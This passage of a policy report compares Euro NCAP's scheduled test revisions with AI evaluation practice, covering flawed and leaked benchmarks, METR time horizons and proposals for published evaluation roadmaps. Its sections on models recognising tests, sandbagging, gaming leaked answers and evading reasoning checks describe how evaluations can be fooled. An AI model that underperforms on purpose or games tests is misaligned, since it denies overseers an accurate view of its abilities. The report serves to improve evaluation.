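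Even so, by 2020 ten carmakers, including Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo, were already installing AEB in their new passenger cars under an arrangement with NHTSA, according to *Effects of nine typical technologies for primary autonomous vehicles on road safety*. American insurers also run their own crash-test programme and have often toughened its requirements, so the United States isn't an example of a market without demanding tests.

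That insurers' programme offers a contrast on advance notice. In 2012 it introduced a frontal test in which only a small part of the car's front hits the barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all from premium brands, only three got one of the top two grades. Euro NCAP gave five stars to 14 of the 17 new models it rated in the first year of its 2023 rules. The results are not directly comparable, because one is for a single crash and the other for a whole rating. But they illustrate a problem with measuring success by headroom. If carmakers use the notice to improve their cars, the new test will have less headroom on its first day.

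China's programme, C-NCAP, revises its rules about every three years, as Euro NCAP now does. It added AEB in 2018, four years after Euro NCAP. *Development of Test Equipment for Pedestrian-Automatic Emergency Braking Based on C-NCAP (2018)* reports that 11 of the 100 points were for AEB, eight of them for avoiding other cars and three for avoiding pedestrians. Another four were for stability control, and the remaining 85 were for protection in a crash.

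The different dates could help isolate the effect of the ratings. A researcher could take models sold in both Europe and China and record when AEB became standard in each market. If European versions got it around 2014 and Chinese versions around 2018, the ratings would be a more convincing explanation than falling sensor prices, which affected both markets. Differences in income, law and local competition could also explain some of the gap. The comparison could provide evidence that the points had an effect, but not that announcing them early did, since it would not include a market that introduced the same points without warning.

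### Schedule, law, technology or competition

The case for tightening tests on a schedule rests mainly on when carmakers responded. They made AEB and lane support standard on most tested cars before the law required them, and AEB for cyclists spread within two years of entering the rating. Vans lagged while they had no rating. Carmakers also had cars ready for the 2023 and 2026 rules when these took effect, which would have been hard without advance notice.

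ETSC's 2016 criticism, *How safe are new cars sold in the EU?*, indirectly supports this case. ETSC noted that a car that only met the legal minimum earned no stars, yet about three quarters of the cars sold that year had five. The law cannot explain why those cars were so far above its minimum.

However, ETSC meant the point as a criticism of relying on ratings. ITS International reported that ETSC considered outdated legal standards the main obstacle to faster progress. ETSC also objected that Euro NCAP tests only a selection of cars each year and does not test every variant. Countries such as Denmark and the Netherlands had given tax breaks to cleaner cars without considering safety, which increased sales of cars with lower ratings. ETSC had earlier found that new cars sold in Central and Eastern Europe had much lower average ratings than those in the west. A voluntary rating does little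 for a buyer whose budget or tax system favours a car with fewer stars, but a legal requirement covers every new car.

The law may also have influenced carmakers before it took effect. The EU revised the General Safety Regulation in 2019, so a company designing a car that year knew AEB would soon be compulsory. That could explain some of the increase between 2017 and 2019, but not the 73 per cent of new models that already had low-speed AEB as standard in 2017. Forty countries, led by Japan and the EU, had also agreed to make AEB standard on new cars, which gave international companies another reason to develop it.

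The effects of technology and competition are harder to separate from those of the schedule. Euro NCAP tends to choose systems that some carmaker already sells, so part of their later spread would have happened anyway as prices fell. New brands also have their own reasons to seek stars, since a five-star rating can reassure European buyers who don't know them. Euro NCAP says the number of Chinese cars it assesses has risen nearly tenfold since 2021. But this competition depends on the rating, because buyers could not easily compare the safety of an unfamiliar car without one.

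The ratings probably brought crash-avoidance equipment to European cars some years earlier than the law alone would have. There is weaker evidence that publishing the dates in advance added to this effect. That evidence is mainly how ready carmakers were when new tests began, and some of that readiness came from companies choosing when to have their cars tested.

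## How AI evaluations are revised today

Carmakers, car buyers and insurers all look at the same Euro NCAP rating, and one organisation decides when it changes. AI has no equivalent. Many organisations write tests for AI models, and each revises or drops its own when it sees fit, so a developer and its customers may rely on different tests, or on different versions of the same one.

### What AI evaluations test and who runs them

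An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and scores the results. Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as repair a program or answer questions about biology. Behaviour tests examine how it acts when it could cheat on a task or mislead its user. Safeguard tests check whether people can get past its protections, for example by tricking it into explaining how to make a weapon. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models.

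Developers test their own models before release and usually publish some of the results in a system card, a document that describes the model and its risks. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models. Independent groups include METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Epoch AI and Vals AI, which run benchmarks and publish the scores.

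The results of AI evaluations can affect whether a company releases a model and what protections it adds first. OpenAI, for example, tracks progress in software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its models. The incentives are therefore more complicated than in car testing, where carmakers always want a higher score. AI developers want a high score on a coding benchmark because it helps sell the model, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities may lead to extra safeguards or a delayed release.

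Independent testers also depend on developers for access. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the removed material. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

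### SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before developers fixed it, and must write its own fix. It passes if the repaired code passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and removed the flawed ones. Companies soon began quoting its scores when they launched models.

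In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these problems. Some tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, so they rejected fixes that worked. Others checked for extra changes that were not in the description.

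The answers had also leaked, because the problems come from public projects and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a problem's identification number.

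These two defects make each other worse, because a model that remembers the published fix can pass a test that a competent engineer would fail. By the audit's figures, about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, were faulty, so a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most about 84 per cent. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent as of 1 September 2026. If Vals AI used all 500 problems with the original tests, the model failed no more than 15 and so passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Some of those passes probably came from memory, though newer models may also be better at guessing what a hidden test requires.

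OpenAI gave no advance notice. It had already switched to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and less severe leaks, and it advised other developers to do the same. It offered no way to convert scores between the two benchmarks.

Evaluators did not all stop using SWE-bench Verified at the same time. Vals AI kept testing new models on it for about six months after OpenAI's announcement, then archived it because scores had saturated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still shows the results. It had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were faulty, well below what OpenAI's audit implies. Because the benchmark had no common expiry date like the one on a Euro NCAP rating, a buyer could find a new score on it six months after OpenAI had abandoned it.

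Even scores on the same problems may not be comparable. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), its test environments, and its limits on how much text a model could process. When it re-ran the main models, their scores improved significantly, although the models had not changed. Its standard graph now leaves out results from before the upgrade.

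### FrontierCode 2.0: a new version before the old one was full

Code that passes an automatic test may still not be good enough to use. In March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these fixes. The four reviewers came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, but their objections went beyond what better tests of the same kind could settle.

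Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, based its own benchmark on that judgement. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending about 40 hours on each task, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026). The criteria cover the quality of the code as well as whether it works.

Less than five months later, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version. The model solutions change 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines of code than in version 1.1. The tasks also have more blocking criteria, which reduce the score to zero if the model misses one. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a fault in one part of a program and the same fault exists in another, the model should fix both without being told.

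Cognition revised the test before the old version saturated, when the best model scored only 54.6 per cent. Eight leading models were within 11 points of one another, and Cognition wanted a test that separated them better and was closer to what users ask for.

Scores that bunch together can mislead buyers. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the launch announcement for its own coding model, includes results on two versions of the Terminal-Bench benchmark. On version 2.1, SWE-2 came first of seven models with 92.8 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9. On version 4, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 per cent and SWE-2 scored 27.3. A buyer who saw only the version 2.1 results would have thought the two models about equally good.

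The only hint of change that Cognition's customers had in the summer was a post on 30 June, in which Cognition (2026) said that model rankings might shift slightly with "coming adjustments to FrontierCode". Cognition gave no date for the adjustments, and it may well have meant version 1.1.

Cognition handled comparability much better. It tested eight models on both versions, each at its best setting:

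| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

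The overlap shows that no single conversion from old scores to new ones would work. Subtracting 20 points from every old score would be roughly right for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon but would put Claude Opus 5.5 far too low. It would also keep SWE-2 in third place, although SWE-2 fell to sixth.

SWE-2's score probably fell because the model inherited a weakness on the harder tasks from Kimi K3, which Cognition trained further to build it. That training added 5.8 points on the old version of the benchmark and 6.2 on the new one, which makes it less likely that Cognition, which also developed the benchmark, had tuned SWE-2 to the old version. An outsider would still want a comparison on tasks that Cognition had no part in writing, because the company may have known what version 2.0 would contain while it was training SWE-2.

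### METR's time horizons: running out of long tasks

METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do each task, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the time a person needs, t:

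p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b log t − a))

The constants a and b differ from model to model. The model's time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, where b log t equals a. A horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

To find where the curve crosses one half, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the set of tasks "nearly saturated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra pointed out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, METR could hardly distinguish the model from one several times more capable.

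On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It did not publish results on longer and harder tasks until more than six months later, in a November update. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

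Long tasks are expensive to calibrate, which explains part of the delay. To time two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, a tester has to pay for 3,200 hours of work, on top of the cost of writing the tasks.

METR's notice was still more useful than the warnings in the other two cases. METR gave no date for a replacement, but while it was still publishing results from the old test, it told readers exactly where that test stopped working. Euro NCAP could have done something similar when side-impact scores were bunching near the top.

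Time horizons should also be easier to compare across versions than percentages, since an hour of human work is an hour in either set of tasks. But the same proportional increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the models than two-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that runs from short tasks to long ones combines these easier and harder increases.

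The human times are another source of error. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, which ignores those who tried and failed, and for some tasks it has only an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Individual horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that more skilled people had done the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time. This matters most when a tester adds harder tasks, as METR has now done.

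Changing the tasks also makes forecasts harder to check. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March Cotra already thought this was much too low. The old tasks cannot be used to check the forecast because their measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. If the new tasks are harder or easier than old tasks of the same length, their results will not clearly show whether the forecast was right.

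The November update also includes tasks that cannot be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff judge them. The staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Models have plenty of room to improve on tasks like these, but scoring is slow and depends on the opinions of a few people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

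### Models that recognise a test

Harder tasks give scores room to rise again, and unpublished ones prevent leaks, but neither stops a model from detecting that it is being tested. A model that recognises a behaviour test could act more carefully than it would in ordinary use, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. On a test of dangerous capabilities, it could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so look safer than it is.

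In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found a mild example of a model inferring how its work would be graded. GPT-5.2 was working on a fault in Django, a widely used web framework, and the tests required an option called edit_only that the task description did not ask for. The model had been told about neither the option nor the tests, but its written reasoning stated that Django had added the option in about version 4.1 and that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". It then wrote code to meet those tests. This is not evidence of sandbagging, because the code was intended to pass, but models may be able to make the same kind of inference in safety tests.

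Testers can check a model's reasoning for signs that it is holding back on purpose, if the developer lets them see that reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR did this for GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to read through the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not holding back on purpose, though METR found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

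Both checks have a weak point. The first works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answers, and a model that had learned to leave out any mention of tests would pass it. The second relies on the developer's word, much as Euro NCAP relies on carmakers to confirm each year that a car has not changed.

A better check is to remove signs that the task is a test, such as tidy instructions or invented company names, and see whether the model behaves differently. This is much like putting different clothes on a pedestrian dummy. Records of how people use the model could provide realistic material, although privacy limits what a developer can share with outsiders.

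### Dates for reviews and dates for tests

In November 2022, carmakers learned that Euro NCAP's rating would change in 2026. None of the three AI replacements had a similar date set in advance. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it said it was building new evaluations but not when they would be ready. METR promises to update its time horizons "periodically" and warns that it may skip some models.

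Rapid progress in AI makes long-range dates harder to set. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and Cognition was on its third version of FrontierCode within five months. A plan that listed exact AI tests three years ahead would be out of date well before most of them began. Testers also have reason to be cautious about publishing details of their tasks, which may end up in training data. A tester could still announce that it will replace a benchmark by a certain month, or once the best model passes a certain score.

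Some rules for AI companies have fixed review dates, but these are not a schedule of tests. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign its safety and security chapter to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. These frameworks set out how a company will identify and limit severe risks. From this requirement, outsiders can tell when a company must review its framework, but not which tests it will add or what result would lead to stricter safeguards. The company could complete the review on time without changing any tests.

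AI testers are better at recording changes they have already made. Epoch AI numbers and dates each version of its SWE-bench setup and says whether it expects the change to affect scores. METR keeps a dated list of updates that includes its own mistakes, such as a statistical error it corrected in March 2026. Euro NCAP's revision tables are sometimes less informative than these records.

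## Drafting a published roadmap for AI evaluations

An AI evaluator that wanted to publish its plans could follow the same steps as Euro NCAP, from choosing what to test to reviewing whether the tests worked. It couldn't copy the three-year cycle, because AI models change too much in that time. It would also need different rules for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a developer may prefer to score low on them.

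### Proposals to rate AI like cars

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has already built a graded rating. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), its working group wanted good grades to be achievable for developers and informative for buyers: "A better score should mean a safer model." *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the full version, which prompts chatbots for harmful answers in 12 areas, including violent crime, self-harm and health advice, and gives each chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

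According to *A New Benchmark for the Risks of AI*, MLCommons wanted its AILuminate benchmark to work like car safety ratings, where companies compete for good scores and the standard then rises. But each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so a chatbot could earn a good grade and still give dangerous advice late in a long conversation.

In May, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute modelled on crash-test ratings. The institute plans to set standards, test the AI products that children use most and publish the results. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that its testers imitate young users, including in longer conversations. The non-profit's chief executive, James Steyer, hopes for a "race to the top" among companies.

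The American broadcaster KEYT objects that ranking the safety of AI tools will probably be far harder than judging a crash, because the tools have so many uses. The institute avoids part of this problem by focusing on one group of users. Its donors include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which raises another problem. The institute says that it alone controls its standards and results, and it bars funders' current employees from its advisory board.

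*The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) recommends following the example of the American insurers' crash-test institute. Insurers pay for injuries, so they have a financial reason to want demanding tests. An AI testing body funded by developers would lack that incentive.

The proposal closest to a schedule comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he called for an American standards body that would update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace saturated ones. Developers would at first submit their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

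### Choosing the risk areas

Euro NCAP can start from injury records, as it did for the reversing test, but AI evaluators have no comparable count of harm. Some of the worst risks they test for, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, have not happened. When a criminal does use a chatbot, people outside the developer may not find out.

Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgement, as Euro NCAP did for its first roadmap. The criteria for its 2026 crash-avoidance tests would also suit AI evaluations: a test should address a real cause of harm, challenge current products and give repeatable results. Past incidents can also help evaluators choose what to test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, test them against real incidents and publish them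 within six months. But an evaluator that chose areas only from past incidents would miss any danger that had not yet caused one.

### When a low score is convenient

Carmakers may tune a car to the test, but they usually have to add some real protection to score well. An AI developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards or a delay can get a low score on a test of weapons knowledge without making the model any safer.

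| Test | Score the developer wants | Honest way to get it | Tuning to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash | High | Build a safer car | Protect only what the dummy hits |
| Useful AI capability | High | Build a better model | Train on leaked answers |
| Dangerous AI capability | Low | Keep dangerous material out of training | Make the model fail on test-like questions |
| AI safeguards | High | Block misuse in general | Block only known attacks |

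Announcing a dangerous-capability test can help, because a developer may respond by removing dangerous material from its training data. But the developer may also train the model to refuse or fail questions that resemble the test, which hides the ability without removing it.

A developer can also get a low score by not trying very hard. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 5 per cent with one attempt and 40 per cent with ten. The model would therefore cross a danger threshold of 20 per cent with ten attempts but not with one. The evaluator should set the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, and should test a version of the model without its safeguards, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

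The evaluator also has to check whether the model is holding back. It can reword the tasks, or briefly train a copy of the model on similar ones. If the score then rises from, say, 10 to 60 per cent, the model probably had most of the ability already. METR read GPT-5's reasoning for the same purpose, but warned that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work. If the evaluator cannot rule out that the model held back, it should treat the model as dangerous, because otherwise a developer would benefit from making the check difficult.

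Safeguard tests are much more like crash tests, because a developer that wants a high score has to block attacks. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes tests of safeguards in one field, such as biology, from attempts to get past all of a model's protections at once. A roadmap should include both, because a developer could block known biology questions and leave a general weakness open. It should also include harmless requests. Just as a car could do well on the track by braking at everything, a model could block all the attacks by refusing every question about viruses, but it would then be useless to a nurse.

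### What to announce and what to withhold

Carmakers and AI developers both need to know early which dangers an evaluator will test for. However, AI developers can gain much more than carmakers from seeing the exact tests in advance, because a model can memorise the questions.

| Information | Benefit of publishing | Cost of publishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Developers can prepare safeguards | They may neglect other areas | Publish early |
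| Scoring and selection rules | Outsiders can check for favouritism | Developers can calculate which tuning pays | Publish before use |
| Dates | Developers can plan releases | They can rush a model out under the old test | Publish early |
| Retirement criteria | The evaluator cannot quietly keep a worn-out test | A developer can hold back a model to delay a change | Publish early |
| Test items | Outsiders can find faulty ones | Answers get into training data | Withhold until retirement |
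| Exact variants | Others can repeat the test | Developers can prepare for each one | Withhold until after the test |

Withholding the items makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it had the problems and their tests. A secret benchmark with the same faults might have stayed in use longer. An evaluator can reduce this risk by letting independent reviewers see the items and publishing retired ones, except any that would help someone build a weapon.

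AILuminate uses both hidden prompts and a practice set that developers can work with. If a model gives safe answers to 98 per cent of the practice prompts but only 85 per cent of equally difficult hidden ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the practice set.

Hidden test questions may leak when an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers, because the developer receives every question. The evaluator needs either an agreement that the developer will not store the questions or train on them, or a way to run the model where the developer cannot see them. Without one of these, the evaluator should assume that the questions have leaked after the first use.

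### How far ahead to set a threshold

Euro NCAP approved its 2028 thresholds in December 2023. An AI evaluator could not sensibly set a score threshold that far ahead. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time, were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow about tenfold in a year. The best public model had a time horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026.

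The table extends that trend. It is an illustration of what a given lead time would mean if the pace held, not a forecast.

| Lead time | Growth | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 270 hours, or about 7 working weeks |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 2,700 hours, or about 1.4 working years |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 28,000 hours, or about 14 working years |

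Suppose that in November 2026 an evaluator announced stricter safeguards from November 2029 for any model with a time horizon 100 times as long as the current best. If the trend held, models would pass that threshold in November 2028, a year before the rule applied. If horizons doubled only every six months, they would be 64 times as long by November 2029, and the rule would affect no model until about March 2030. According to Cotra, horizons doubled about every six months on average from 2019 to 2025, so a slowdown of this size is plausible.

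Errors in today's measurements shift the dates less than errors in the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. At 3.6 months per doubling, this changes when models reach a threshold by at most two months. A slowdown to six months per doubling would delay a 1,000-fold increase by two years.

Forecasts are uncertain even over shorter periods. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the end of the year ranged from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 hours (80th percentile), a gap of nearly one and a half doublings. METR's November figure of 27 hours is within that range, though it is based on different tasks.

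The trend also may not hold for other kinds of work. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A threshold based on benchmark tasks could therefore take effect well before models could do equally long work in practice. An evaluator would need separate thresholds and review dates for biology, hacking and software.

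For dangerous capabilities, the roadmap should define the threshold by the harm a model could enable. For example, the threshold could be the point at which novices using the model can complete a critical step towards a weapon. An evaluator could test for this with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. The definition can stay the same for years while the evaluator changes the tasks that measure it.

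Grades for safeguards can instead become stricter as the field improves. AILuminate grades chatbots relative to a reference system, so evaluators can raise the standard by choosing a safer reference, without predicting future scores. Relative grading would be unsafe for weapons knowledge, because a model that helps novices make a pathogen is just as dangerous if its rivals do too.

### Revising by date, by score or by both

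By the same arithmetic, a test that can measure models with horizons up to eight times the current best would last for three doublings, or 10.8 months. To last three years, as Euro NCAP's rating does, it would need tasks that take a person about 14 working years, and nobody could time people on tasks that long.

An evaluator can replace a test on a fixed date, or start work on a replacement when the best model reaches a certain level. If the replacement takes b months to build and horizons double every d months, work should start when the best model's horizon reaches 2^(−b ÷ d) of the test's upper limit. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 31 per cent for a six-month build and 10 per cent for a one-year build.

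The table applies three rules to the test with room for three doublings, assuming a six-month build and a trigger at 30 per cent.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Old test reaches its limit | 10.8 months | 18 months |
| Replacement by date, once a year | 12 months, too late | 12 months, 6 months early |
| Replacement triggered by score | 10.5 months, just in time | 13.6 months, 4.4 months early |
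| Whichever comes first | 10.5 months, just in time | 12 months, 6 months early |

A fixed date is easy to plan for and easy for outsiders to check, but when progress is fast, the test can become useless before that date. A trigger adapts to the pace of progress, but models improve in jumps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, when a doubling time of 3.6 months would have put it at about eight. A cautious evaluator would therefore set the trigger below the calculated level.

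Developers can also delay a score-based trigger by keeping a strong model private. A model that underperforms on a dangerous-capability test has the same effect. Combining the trigger with a fixed, known date limits the delay, because the test changes by that date whatever the scores are. The drawback is that the evaluator sometimes replaces a test that still works.

Hassabis's quarterly updates would roughly match the pace of progress, but designing four new sets of tests a year would be expensive, especially as METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It would be more practical to review the tests every quarter and replace only those close to the limit of what they can measure.

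### Piloting a test and putting it into use

Euro NCAP monitored its far-side crash test for two years before the results counted. At the current pace, AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) would grow 100-fold in two years, so a pilot of an AI evaluation can last only a few months. That is enough time to have experts attempt the tasks, find faulty ones, check that repeated runs give consistent results, and test several models on the old and new versions of the evaluation.

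Euro NCAP can safely leave a bad result out of the rating while it is trialling a test. But if a pilot of an AI evaluation shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the evaluator has to tell the developer and the authorities at once, even though the test does not count yet.

The small number of leading developers is also a problem. Euro NCAP sets its thresholds partly from recent results, and it assessed 108 cars in 2025. If only four or five companies make the most capable AI models, one unusual model can shift the average a long way, and readers can guess whose results an anonymous pilot describes. Those companies also know the most about testing their models. Hassabis proposes consulting them on the first tests and later having the standards body write its own. Until then, the body could limit their influence by publishing their objections along with its replies.

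If a model fails a test 30 days before its planned release, the developer has little time to fix the problem and a strong incentive to dispute the result. An evaluator could test an earlier version several months before release and use the last 30 days to confirm that nothing important has changed.

### Dating results when models change

A year stamp is enough for most car ratings, but an AI result should also give the exact model version, the tools and safeguards in place, the number of attempts the model had, and the version of the test. Without these details, a buyer cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one the evaluator tested.

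AI results should also expire much sooner than Euro NCAP's. A car's body protects people about as well two years after the test, but an AI safeguard can become less effective without changing, because people find new ways around it. Safeguard results should therefore expire soonest, perhaps after six months.

Developers can also update a model at any time. *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) criticised car safety ratings for relying on mostly static scenarios and proposed a simulated test quick enough to repeat after every software update. AI evaluators could run a short set of tests after each model update and repeat the full assessment only if the scores changed noticeably.

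This does not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A rating can cover only the original version, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst in a comparison of how AI agents behave, run by the security company Gray Swan. Models cheated in between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent of runs. A test with such a wide range leaves plenty of room for models to improve, but for open models an evaluator should also measure how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

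### Checking for tuning and reviewing the tests

Euro NCAP's random checks would also work well in AI evaluations, where they cost less because no test destroys a car. *NeuroNCAP* (2024), a benchmark for self-driving software modelled on Euro NCAP's tests, makes small random changes to each scenario and runs it several times. A chatbot evaluator could likewise vary the wording, the language or the fictional company in each task.

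*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that the comparison with cars fails here. Engineers understand the physics of a crash, so they can expect a car that withstands one at 100 km/h to withstand a slower one. Nobody has a similar theory of how AI models behave, and a model that behaves well on a benchmark may behave badly in daily use.

Cars and AI differ less than this suggests. A car that does well in a severe crash may still protect older people poorly in a milder one, and a few traffic cones can disrupt its braking. The lack of a theory for AI is a reason to test many more variations and to avoid presenting a good grade as a guarantee.

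Testing alone also cannot rule out rare failures. If 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous advice from a chatbot all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million similar attempts by the public would produce about 1,000 successes.

Euro NCAP's tests can be compared with injuries in real crashes, but AI evaluators have no equivalent data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a system of independent auditors, with standards that change in response to real-world outcomes. For this to work, developers would have to report incidents in a common format, along with how many people used the model and for what. Until they do, an evaluator can at least count the serious failures that appeared after a model's release and check how many its tests had predicted. If most of those failures fell outside the areas it tests,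 it should change the areas before making the existing tests harder.

### Who could hold evaluators to a schedule

No outside body makes Euro NCAP keep to its dates, and its median delay was a year. An AI evaluator could make the same kind of voluntary promise, but AI models' time horizons would grow tenfold during a year's delay, so the evaluator would need a stronger reason than Euro NCAP has to meet its dates.

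Current rules offer little help because the laws in California, New York and Illinois that METR lists, like the EU's Code of Practice, apply to AI companies and not to independent evaluators. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. A law requiring audits could also require the auditors to publish a revision schedule and keep to it.

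Hassabis models his proposed AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded by the American securities industry and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC would also supervise the AI body, according to Fortune (2026). Such a supervisor could demand an explanation for every missed date.

Critics have raised several objections to the plan:

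- Conflicts of interest. Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, welcomed the idea but warned against leaving decisions to the government and big technology companies. Hassabis proposes independent experts on the board, though most of the money would probably come from industry.
- Foreign developers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* finds it unclear why they would submit to an American body. Access to the American market would be a strong reason for many, but it would not stop people from downloading an open model released elsewhere.
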